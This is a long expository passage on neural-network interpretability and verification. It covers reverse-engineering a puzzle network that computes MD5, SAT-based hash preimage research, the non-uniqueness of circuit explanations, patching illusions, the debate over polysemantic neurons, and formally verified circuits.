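The puzzle is also a verification problem, because it asks whether any input makes the output 1. Alex wrote the whole network as an integer program, with an extra variable to record whether each ReLU was on or off, and gave it to a solver. The solver ran without finishing, so he looked for ways to make the problem smaller:

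1. Some neurons had a single incoming edge with a weight of 1. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the neurons did nothing except pass on a value like this. A value that has already been through a ReLU can't be negative, so a second ReLU leaves it alone, and Alex could merge the two neurons.
2. If all of a neuron's incoming weights were positive, its ReLU never had a negative sum to remove. He could connect its inputs directly to the next layer.
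3. Two neurons in the same layer with identical inputs always had the same value, so he could merge them too.

Repeating these steps cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. The steps also showed that there were only a few kinds of neuron and that the same circuits appeared in many layers.

Alex then propagated ranges of possible values through the network, as the simplest verifiers do. This worked well because many neurons turned out to have very narrow ranges, such as 0 to 1. He switched to a SAT solver, using one true-or-false variable for each value that each neuron could take, or 200,000 variables in total. After a day the solver had reduced them to 20,000, but it could not reduce them further.

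These reductions are safer than the deletions in a circuit search because each one preserves the network's function exactly instead of approximately. Alex now had a much smaller problem with the same answer, but he still couldn't read it or solve it.

### A guess about the designer

After many days, he began thinking about the puzzle's designer. The puzzle presumably had a solution. A SAT solver would probably have solved a network with random weights, so the designer must have chosen a function that search and optimisation could not invert. Hash functions are the standard example.

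Alex asked ChatGPT for a list of common hash functions and compared them with a plot of the layers' widths. The plot repeated exactly, with 32 periods of length 48. He asked whether any common hash function used 32 blocks of computation, and the answer was that nearly all did.

To find out which one it was, he ran strings through the network and compared the values at the second-to-last layer with several common hashes of the same strings, which he calculated with ordinary programs. Only MD5, a hash function from 1992, matched.

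Each match was strong evidence, because an unrelated function would produce the same 128 bits by chance about once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. But the matches covered only the strings he had tried.

### MD5's 64 steps and the network's 32 blocks

MD5 has 64 steps, not 32. It splits a padded message into sixteen 32-bit words and keeps four 32-bit numbers, A, B, C and D. Each step computes

new B = B + rotate(F(B, C, D) + A + K + M)

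where M is one of the message words, K is a constant, and F combines bits according to a rule that changes every 16 steps. "Rotate" shifts the bits to the left and brings those that fall off the end back in on the right. The additions keep only the last 32 bits. The old values of B, C and D then move to C, D and A.

If each block contained two steps, there would be 32 blocks, but at 48 layers each they would fill only 1,536 of the network's 2,721 layers. Dividing all the layers among 64 steps gives about 42 each. That is plausible, because Jane Street used about 20 layers for an adder and an MD5 step has to complete one sum before the rotation and another after it. Two steps would then take about 85 layers, so the period of 48 in the published account is hard to explain.

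ChatGPT's answer was also doubtful, since SHA-1 has 80 steps and SHA-256 has 64. The number 32 was therefore poor evidence for a hash function. It led Alex to the right idea, but the good evidence for that idea came from comparing actual hashes.

The network's dimensions gave better clues, but only to someone already considering hash functions. Its last layers compare 16 bytes, or 128 bits, which is the length of an MD5 hash. SHA-1 produces 160 bits and SHA-256 produces 256. MD5 also processes messages in 64-byte blocks and needs at least 9 bytes for padding, so a single block holds at most 55 bytes of message, the size of the network's input.

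### Why the solver stalled

The first 16 steps of MD5 are easy to reverse because each uses a different message word. Anyone who knows A, B, C and D before a step can choose the new B and solve for the word that produces it:

M = rotate back(new B − B) − F(B, C, D) − A − K

Four such choices in a row set all four numbers, so reaching any hash after 16 steps is simple. From step 17, the steps reuse the same words, so each word must suit two steps at once, then three, and finally four.

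Researchers measure progress by inverting shortened versions, which means finding a message that gives a chosen hash after only some of the steps. SAT solvers managed 26 steps in 2007 and 28 in 2012. The record stood until Zaikin (2024), in *Inverting Step-Reduced SHA-1 and MD5 by Parameterized SAT Solvers*, reached 29. Zaikin's *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256*, an extended version of that work, gives the cost:

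| Steps of MD5 | Time to find a message | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 4 seconds | 1 |
| 28 | 32 minutes | 1 |
| 29 | 4 days 17 hours | 192 |

The last step took about 40,000 times as much processor time as the one before it, although it increased the formula's variables by only 3%, from 7,168 to 7,392. To get that far, Zaikin had to construct a series of problems between 28 and 29 steps in difficulty, in which the last step used only some of the bits of its message word. Zaikin tuned the solver on the easier ones and then split the full problem into many parts. With default settings, the same search found nothing in seven days. Seven solvers from the 2024 SAT competition also failed. Zaikin expects 30 steps to need new techniques, and the problem Alex gave the solver had all 64 steps.

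In Zaikin's formulas, each extra step of MD5 adds 224 variables, so a formula for all 64 steps would have about 15,000. Alex could not get his formula below 20,000 variables. The comparison is rough because he encoded the problem differently, but it suggests that his reductions had removed most of the network's redundancy and left little more than MD5 itself.

Cryptographers have not made full MD5 practical to invert by other means. Since 2004 they have been able to find pairs of messages with the same hash, but that doesn't help them find a message for a given hash. Sasaki and Aoki's *Finding Preimages in Full MD5 Faster Than Exhaustive Search* describes the first method that beats trying messages at random, but it still needs about 1.4 × 10³⁷ evaluations, down from 3.4 × 10³⁸. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) improved on the known attacks in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, but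 their attack is also theoretical.

### Wrong on long inputs

Alex had no proof that the network always computed MD5, and he soon found that it produced the wrong hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. He hoped this might be a deliberate weakness and spent two days tracing it.

This time tracing worked. He had Gemini write an MD5 program, recorded the values of its variables on a given input, and searched the network's blocks for the same values, which let him match the neurons to the variables in MD5. He had failed earlier when he was looking for any readable part of the network, but now he knew which values to look for.

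The fault was in the first seven layers. MD5 adds the message's length in bits, split into bytes, to the end of the message. A length of 384 bits should become 128, 1, 0, 0, because 128 + 1 × 256 = 384. The network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 instead, although a byte can't exceed 255. Later layers converted the 384 to eight bits. Seven of them were 1, which together stand for 254, and the last held the remaining 130, but a bit can only be 0 or 1.

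By this explanation, the fault should begin at exactly 32 characters, which is 256 bits. The published account gives the limit as more than 32 characters in one place and as 256 bits or more in another.

Alex's earlier comparisons could have included thousands of short strings without revealing this. The hypothesis was correct for inputs of up to 31 characters and false for the other lengths the network accepts, 32 to 55. If the designer had chosen a password longer than 31 characters, a search for a text with the right MD5 hash would have rejected the correct answer.

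Alex wrote a modified version of MD5 that reproduced the fault, but it looked just as hard to invert. He sent his findings to Jane Street and learned that the bug was an accident. The reply encouraged him to try once more.

### Two English words

The designer had made the answer easy to guess for anyone who knew which hash to compare it with. It was two lowercase English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog", and the puzzle's description and code contained small hints of this. Alex had already tried a list of the 10,000 most popular words, which was too short. With a longer list he found the answer, "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. The essay argues that general methods using large amounts of computation beat methods that build in human knowledge.

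Running the network once on "bitter lesson" confirms the answer, since the output is 1. The gaps in the MD5 hypothesis therefore don't make the solution less certain, but they would matter a great deal for predicting the network's output on other inputs.

*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* presents a faster route, which reads the 16-byte hash from the last two layers and finds the answer in about 1.2 seconds. It concludes that the other 2,719 layers were never needed. This is true only for someone who already knows that those layers compute MD5, since otherwise the 16 bytes are just numbers. Its list of phrases to try also came from Sutton's essay, an unlikely place to look without some idea of the answer.

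The same write-up calls "bitter lesson" the only input that the network accepts, which is almost certainly wrong. There are so many possible texts that, if hashes are spread evenly, more than 10²² strings of 31 printable characters should also pass. Alex's SAT solver failed even though there were an enormous number of correct answers to find.

### Restating a problem before searching

Alex solved the puzzle by replacing the question "Which input makes this network output 1?" with "Which text has this MD5 hash?", and then with "Which two English words have this MD5 hash?"

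The first change made each guess much faster to test, but left a problem that nobody can solve in general. The second made the search small, because a list of 100,000 words gives 10 billion pairs, which an ordinary computer can hash in minutes or hours. In principle, somebody who noticed the hint could have run the network itself on pairs of words without learning about MD5. So the final search's success doesn't prove that understanding the mechanism was necessary, although that understanding is how Alex found the answer.

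In cryptography, stating the problem better can reduce computing time far more than using a faster solver. Zaikin's SAT search took 18 hours and 33 minutes on 192 cores to invert 19 of SHA-256's 64 steps for one output. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, inverts the same number of steps in a median of 19.5 seconds on one core, after 18 seconds of preparation. Wain's messages also follow the standard padding rules, which Zaikin's problem left out.

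The improvement comes from algebra. One of SHA-256's operations takes three numbers, e, f and g, and copies each bit from f where e has a 1 and from g where e has a 0. If every bit of e is 1, g has no effect. Building on earlier work by Basra, Wain sets certain intermediate values to all ones, which removes some of the links between the early and late parts of the computation. A program can then solve the remaining equations in sequence using lookup tables. This method excludes many possible answers but makes it easy to find one, much as Alex's did when he considered only pairs of words.

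A similar idea helped with MD4, the 48-step predecessor of MD5. In 1998, Hans Dobbertin proposed forcing the values at 12 of the steps to equal a constant. Zaikin (2024) used related constraints to invert 43 steps in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*. This approach doesn't work on MD5, and Wain's method also quickly becomes slow as steps are added. One more step of SHA-256 raises its running time to about 191 hours on a ten-core computer.

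### A network with a designer

A person designed the puzzle network, and most of what helped Alex depended on this. He could merge neurons without changing the result because their weights were exactly 1. Trained weights rarely have such exact values, so similar merges would usually be approximations, and their errors could build up over many layers. The repeated blocks came from a named algorithm with a published specification, so he could compare the network with a correct program one variable at a time.

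His most important guess was about what a puzzle designer would want. A training program has no such intentions, so this kind of reasoning doesn't apply to a trained network. People can still recognise a known algorithm in one, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition, but they have to find the clues in the network itself.

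## When different explanations pass the same tests

If an explanation of a network reproduces a 128-bit hash on many strings, a rival explanation of how the network handles those strings is very unlikely to be correct. Most tests of trained networks are far weaker, and two different explanations can pass all of them. This is the problem of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the tests could, in principle, rule out every alternative.

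### Six circuits for one logic gate

The logic gate XOR ("exclusive or") outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, this network computes it:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)
h₂ = ReLU(b − a)
h₃ = ReLU(a + b)
h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)
y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄

The answer counts as true when y is above ½.

| a | b | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
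| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit by setting neurons to zero. Six of the 16 possible subsets of the four neurons give the right answer on every input. Choosing the smallest still leaves two circuits, each with two neurons. The circuit of h₁ and h₂ checks whether either input exceeds the other. The circuit of h₃ and h₄ counts the inputs that are on and subtracts 2 if both are.

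Here both accounts are true but incomplete, because the network runs the two methods in parallel. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on the name-completion circuit would reveal this, since the full network still works without h₁ and h₂.

A second ambiguity remains even if everyone agrees on the circuit. In the circuit of h₁ and h₂, the two neurons are never both 1. The step that combines them could therefore be an OR gate or another XOR gate, because those gates differ only when both inputs are 1. Forcing both neurons to 1 makes their sum 2, which favours OR, but the network never reaches that state by itself.

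### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues did this kind of enumeration systematically. They trained small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions (functions of true-or-false inputs, such as XOR) and tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The other is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network where swapping activations has the effect the algorithm predicts.

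Neither strategy gave a unique answer. These are the counts for a network trained on XOR:

| Test | What passed it perfectly |
|---|---|
| The circuit gives the right output on every input | 85 circuits |
| Each neuron in the circuit acts as its assigned logic gate | About 536 interpretations per circuit, on average |
| Swapped activations change the output as the algorithm predicts | 159 minimal matches between an algorithm and parts of the network |

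Some of this variety may be harmless. If one researcher calls a neuron's high value "true" and another calls it "false", the first may see an AND gate where the second sees its negation, although they agree about what the neuron does. The variety in the third test is harder to dismiss, because several different algorithms passed it and the same algorithm also matched different parts of the network. Researchers often treat passing such a test as the strongest evidence they can get.

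The counts don't carry over directly to language models. A function with four possible inputs puts few constraints on an explanation, and more varied inputs would rule out many accidental matches. But a larger network has far more candidate explanations, and nobody can list them all.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic view that having several explanations does not matter, because an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Both two-neuron circuits perfectly predict the XOR network's answers on the four inputs, so someone who needs only those answers has no reason to choose between them.

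The reply is weaker when conditions change. On the input (½, ½), h₁ + h₂ is 0 and h₃ − 2h₄ is 1. The full network outputs 1, which counts as true, so a researcher relying on the first circuit would predict the wrong answer. Deleting h₁ and h₂ would also fail to disable the behaviour. People often want explanations of AI systems so that they can predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs or remove something unwanted.

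Researchers who want a unique explanation can set stricter requirements for it. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence, and researchers can sometimes use a proof to decide between competing explanations. They can also look for an experiment where two specific explanations predict different results, as one team did with modular addition.

### The Clock and the Pizza

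Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which places numbers on a circle and multiplies waves to add their angles. Others used a previously unknown algorithm. Zhong and colleagues called the first the Clock and the second the Pizza. Both place the numbers on circles, so finding the regular waves that gave Nanda's team its first clue doesn't show which algorithm a network uses.

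Instead of adding the two angles, the Pizza averages the two positions, which gives the midpoint of the straight line between them. Here are four pairs that add up to 1 modulo 7, using the same circle as before:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 205.7° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 25.7° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 5 | 205.7° | 0.62 |
| 2 and 6 | 25.7° | 0.22 |

The two directions are exactly opposite, so all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, and together the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. To find the right line, the network has to treat opposite points alike. Absolute values do this, and ReLUs can compute them, as in the absolute-difference network. If t is the sum of the two angles, then

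|cos(t/2)| − |sin(t/2)| ≈ cos(t)

The two algorithms therefore give a candidate answer *c* different scores, where w is again 2πk/p:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza's score is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the signal weak for two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, such as 2 and 6. The network compensates by using several frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

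The Clock and Pizza algorithms choose the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues used two predictions other than accuracy to distinguish them. The score for the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers in the Pizza but not in the Clock. The Pizza also uses only the sum of the two positions, so a small change to the first number's position should have the same effect as the same change to the second's. In the Clock, the effect of changing one number's position depends on the position of the other.

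A test of the second prediction compared the gradients for the two positions, using a measure that equals 1 when the gradients point the same way. The average was about 0.99 for a transformer whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally and about 0.33 for one with ordinary attention, so the first network fits the Pizza and the second is much closer to the Clock. Other networks ran imperfect versions of both algorithms in parallel, and small changes to the training settings or starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned.

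These results don't refute the explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, but they show that another network trained on the same task may work differently. Researchers had little reason to compare those gradients until someone had described the Pizza algorithm.

### Patching a path the network doesn't use

Interventions can support a false explanation, as correlations can, although they are supposed to be stronger evidence. Researchers often patch a single direction (a combination of neurons) in a component's activations, because one component can carry several quantities. Some methods train a program to find a direction that changes the output as expected.

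Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can mislead in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their argument uses a network of this kind, with one input x and three neurons:

h₁ = x
h₂ = 0
h₃ = x
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ produces it. The first neuron carries x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 5 and patches in the value of h₁ + h₂ from a run on 9, leaving h₁ − h₂ and h₃ unchanged. The sum rises from 5 to 9 while the difference stays at 5, so h₁ becomes 7 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 5 = 9, the same as if the input had been 9.

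Neither neuron affects the output in normal operation, even though the result seems to show that the network stores x in h₁ + h₂ and reads it from there. The patch took information from the first neuron, which nothing reads, and used it to switch on a path that is normally dormant. Patching the second neuron alone exposes the problem, because that neuron is zero in both runs and the patch has no effect.

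Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. Patching one direction within an MLP shifted the model's choice of name, but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect on it. They found more cases in models recalling facts. A direction at a place suggested by the hand-built name-completion circuit did hold up, so they did not dismiss patching directions altogether. But a change in the output alone does not show that the model normally uses the patched direction.

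Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the original paper's definition, so the proposed check may reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

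This reply does not refute the three-neuron example, because the second neuron is zero on every input. In language models, activations are rarely exactly zero, and one quantity may be spread across many neurons, only some of which affect the next step. The difference between a dormant path and a weakly active one can therefore be a matter of degree.

### Cat faces, car fronts and a V

In October 2026, the news covered a similar disagreement about a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it was the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that seems to have several unrelated functions. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that "the neuron just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it".

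The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. If so, the concepts that share a neuron are an arbitrary mixture, and researchers must first separate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire who previously worked on interpreting neurons at OpenAI, helped to establish this view but now rejects it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he argues that the neuron detects a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts.

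The two explanations predict the same responses to ordinary photographs of cats and cars. They differ on V shapes in other objects, such as open scissors or a shirt collar, because a V detector should respond to those too. They may also differ on what later neurons do with the signal.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons in the network's early layers into simpler features. But splitting this neuron would not prove that its parts were unrelated, because an autoencoder might also split a genuine V detector into "V on a cat" and "V on a car".

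### What Cammarata found

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents evidence from more than one neuron. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the smaller versions should have had more neurons that mixed such concepts. He found neurons for broader concepts instead, such as one for many kinds of car.

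The essay also withdraws the example that originally introduced superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found the circuit in 2019 and thought it stored the car feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audits count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as its two poles. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He explains many of the offshoots as growth during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain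 "iy".

Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations an auditor includes and on what counts as one thing. He keeps the overall score because early reviewers wanted a rough number, but warns against treating it as precise. An imaginative reader can also link many pairs of concepts after the fact, including pairs less plainly related than "diy" and "do it yourself", so a plausible story about a neuron is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

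Even if superposition is the wrong explanation, neurons may not be the right units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways in which a neuron can end up with several jobs. In the simplest, two concepts p and q share two neurons:

h₁ = p + q
h₂ = p − q

Each neuron responds to both concepts, but there are enough neurons for both, and (h₁ + h₂)/2 recovers p exactly. A researcher who studied the neurons one at a time would still see mixtures of the two concepts.

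### Objections and later evidence

The critics mostly questioned how much the findings matter. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the hard problems as hard as before. According to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, researchers understand under 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. Hilton also objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

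Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), his complaint was that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly.

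Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. Knowing what most neurons respond to helps researchers understand a network, but they still have to work out what it computes. Cammarata accepted that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Potts's description has fit less well since 10 November, when Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's firings by which earlier neurons caused them and which later ones used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

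They then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. This test covered only strong activations.
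- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. Even a vague description would do well, because random text is seldom about a neuron's subject. Passing the third is more impressive, since the description had to lead to something outside the sample. None of the tests shows that a neuron represents one concept. Tigges and colleagues say that whether it does can depend on what counts as a concept, so they concentrate on what neurons do. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

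Two replies followed on the forum LessWrong. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that nobody knows whether it applies to companies' models with unpublished architectures. testingthewaters also pointed out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones unlike the training data. A description that works on ordinary text may fail in those situations.

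The other reply tested whether the sparsity result holds more widely. On 28 November, inneratom-ai (2026) reported in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, reading the descriptions of the neurons the largest model needs for one token would take more than three days without a break.

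The same study found that Goodfire's figure leaves out a block of neurons that processes every token. With that block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. These results make the network look less sparse, but they don't show whether each neuron has one main job. inneratom-ai plans to run a labelling study next to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

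## Proofs about circuits and about human explanations

A proof can rule out more rival explanations than tests on a sample of inputs, but only after someone turns an explanation into a statement a program can check.

### A verifier inside a circuit search

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (February 2026), Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan use the verifier α,β-CROWN to search for circuits. Their search goes through a network's parts one at a time and deletes a part only if the verifier proves that, without it, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every input in a region. An ordinary search decides what to delete by running the circuit on sample inputs.

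Verifiers normally analyse one network, but this question compares two. The researchers therefore place a copy of the network beside the original and hold every part of the copy outside the circuit at a fixed value, such as zero. They feed both the same input and treat the pair as a single network. The verifier then looks for an input on which the two outputs differ by more than δ.

A circuit that keeps only the first neuron of the absolute-difference network, h₁ = ReLU(a − b), matches the network exactly when each input stays within 1 of (5, 2). In that range, *a* is at least 4 and *b* is at most 3, so the other neuron, h₂, is always 0. If each input can move by up to 2, the verifier can return the counterexample (3, 4), where the network outputs 1 and the circuit outputs 0.

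A similar encoding tests whether a circuit depends on the choice of patch. The circuit's input stays at (5, 2), while the parts outside the circuit take their values from a run of the full network on a second input that can vary. If the second input is (3, 4), then h₂ is 1 and the patched circuit outputs 4 instead of 3. Such a proof covers every patch the region can produce, so nobody has to choose between zeros, averages and samples as patch values.

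Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits that the same search found using samples. A circuit counts as robust if it stays within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Network's task | How the search checks a deletion | Average time | Average size | Robust circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Samples | 0.31 seconds | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Proof | 612 seconds | 15.8 neurons | 100% |
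| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Samples | 0.23 seconds | 16.5 filters | 46.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Proof | 2,971 seconds | 19.2 filters | 100% |

The 100% scores follow from the design, since the search keeps any part that it can't prove unnecessary. The more informative results are that about four in five of the sampled MNIST circuits failed somewhere in the region, and that the certified circuits needed only about three more neurons on average. But the search took about 2,000 times as long on MNIST and 13,000 times as long on CIFAR-10.

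Circuits were also sensitive to the patch. Of the MNIST circuits found by patching with zeros, 58.0% stayed within the tolerance for every patch in the region, as did 33.3% of the CIFAR-10 circuits found by patching with averages.

These experiments used small image classifiers and small regions around chosen images. A circuit that provably matches the network near one handwritten 7 may not match it on a 7 in different handwriting. The method also needs many verifier queries per circuit, so it can't yet handle networks too large for even a single query.

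Circuits often change with the dataset used to find them. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this with a different guarantee. It runs any search algorithm on random subsets of the data and certifies that the resulting circuit is stable. A stable circuit can still be unfaithful, because the search could return the same wrong circuit every time.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two true-or-false inputs and six parts:

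v₁ = x₂
v₂ = v₃ = x₁
v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂

The network combines all six parts with XOR. Equal values cancel in pairs, and v₆ is always false, so the output is x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
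| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

In the locally minimal circuit, v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing both leaves v₁, which works by itself. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ has no components that can be removed this way, but it is twice as large as the smallest circuit.

Stronger grades of minimality generally take more computation. Binary search can find a quasi-minimal circuit using a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the network's size. Making repeated passes until no single component can be deleted gives a locally minimal circuit, but the number of checks can grow with the square of the network's size.

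A single greedy pass always ends with a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic, which means that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If the final circuit could lose some group of parts and remain faithful, then when the search tested any part in that group, the circuit without that part still contained the whole of the smaller faithful circuit. By monotonicity it was faithful too. The search would therefore have deleted the part, so the part could not be in the final circuit. Faithfulness is not monotonic in the XOR network, because v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not.

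Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds when a circuit must match the network for every input in a region and for every patch that the same region, or a larger one, can produce. Adding a part back then replaces a patched value with another value that the proof already covers. The result also requires that, for any mixture of activations from different inputs, some single input produces that mixture. The absolute-difference network fails this condition if the region includes both (5, 2) and (2, 5), because mixing their activations can make both neurons positive, and no single input does that.

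Monotonicity also gives a way to find the smallest circuit. Suppose a circuit works if it contains p and at least one of q and r. Removing p breaks every circuit, and so does removing both q and r. Every working circuit must therefore include something from {p} and something from {q, r}, and the smallest selections that do so are {p, q} and {p, r}. The researchers' program searches for blocking sets of up to three parts, which are sets like {p} and {q, r} whose removal breaks every circuit. It then uses a solver to find the smallest selection that includes something from each set. No working circuit can be smaller than this selection, so if the verifier proves that the selection works, it is a smallest circuit. In some runs, the greedy search had already found a circuit of this size.

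Even a proof that a circuit is minimal may not settle which explanation is right. For example, the XOR network has five subset-minimal circuits: v₁ alone, and each pairing of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅.

### A checked circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved claims about a circuit in a model roughly the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit determines whether the model closes a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. It has three edges, which run from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output.

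A solver checked four properties of the circuit on 1,280 fixed prompts. The circuit always chooses the right mark, and irrelevant changes to a prompt don't affect its choice. Every edge matters on at least some prompts. The choice stays the same when each number in the final residual stream changes by up to 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

The last property has a simple exact test. Let m be the gap between the scores of the right and wrong marks, and let u and u′ be the lists of weights that produce those scores. If each number in the residual stream can change by at most ε, the gap can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between u and u′. The choice is therefore safe when

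m > ε × (|u₁ − u′₁| + |u₂ − u′₂| + …)

There are only 1,280 prompts, so running the circuit on each one would be enough to check its answers. The solver adds exact arithmetic and covers the infinitely many small changes to the residual stream.

The larger limitation is that Somani changed the model to make the proof possible. The changes included training it with a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax, removing its layer normalisation and replacing attention heads with short programs that choose positions by fixed rules. Attempts to verify circuits found in the model by automated search failed. On a similar bracket task, a circuit gave exactly the right answers only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

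In an earlier test, a model with about 8,000 parameters learned to bypass one of these programs when it was retrained with the program inside it. Somani therefore froze everything except the weights that carry the program's output, so training can't create a new bypass. The proof shows that a transformer of this size can contain a checkable mechanism, but it doesn't explain how the original model closes quotations.

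### Explanations that shorten proofs

Running a network on every input in a finite set proves how accurate it is on that set. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the idea that someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work. The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees then measure the quality of the explanation.

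The experiments used 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, trained to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K was 4 and the numbers ran from 0 to 63, giving 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. On average, the transformers answered 99.92% of the inputs correctly.

The researchers found that the head attends mostly to large numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input 3, 12, 7, 10, the 12 therefore gets about 92% of the attention, which is enough to determine the output.

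Each proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes the weights and computes a lower bound on the accuracy. The argument shows that this bound is valid for any network with the same architecture, even if the explanation is wrong, though a bad explanation can make the bound too low to be useful. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

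| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
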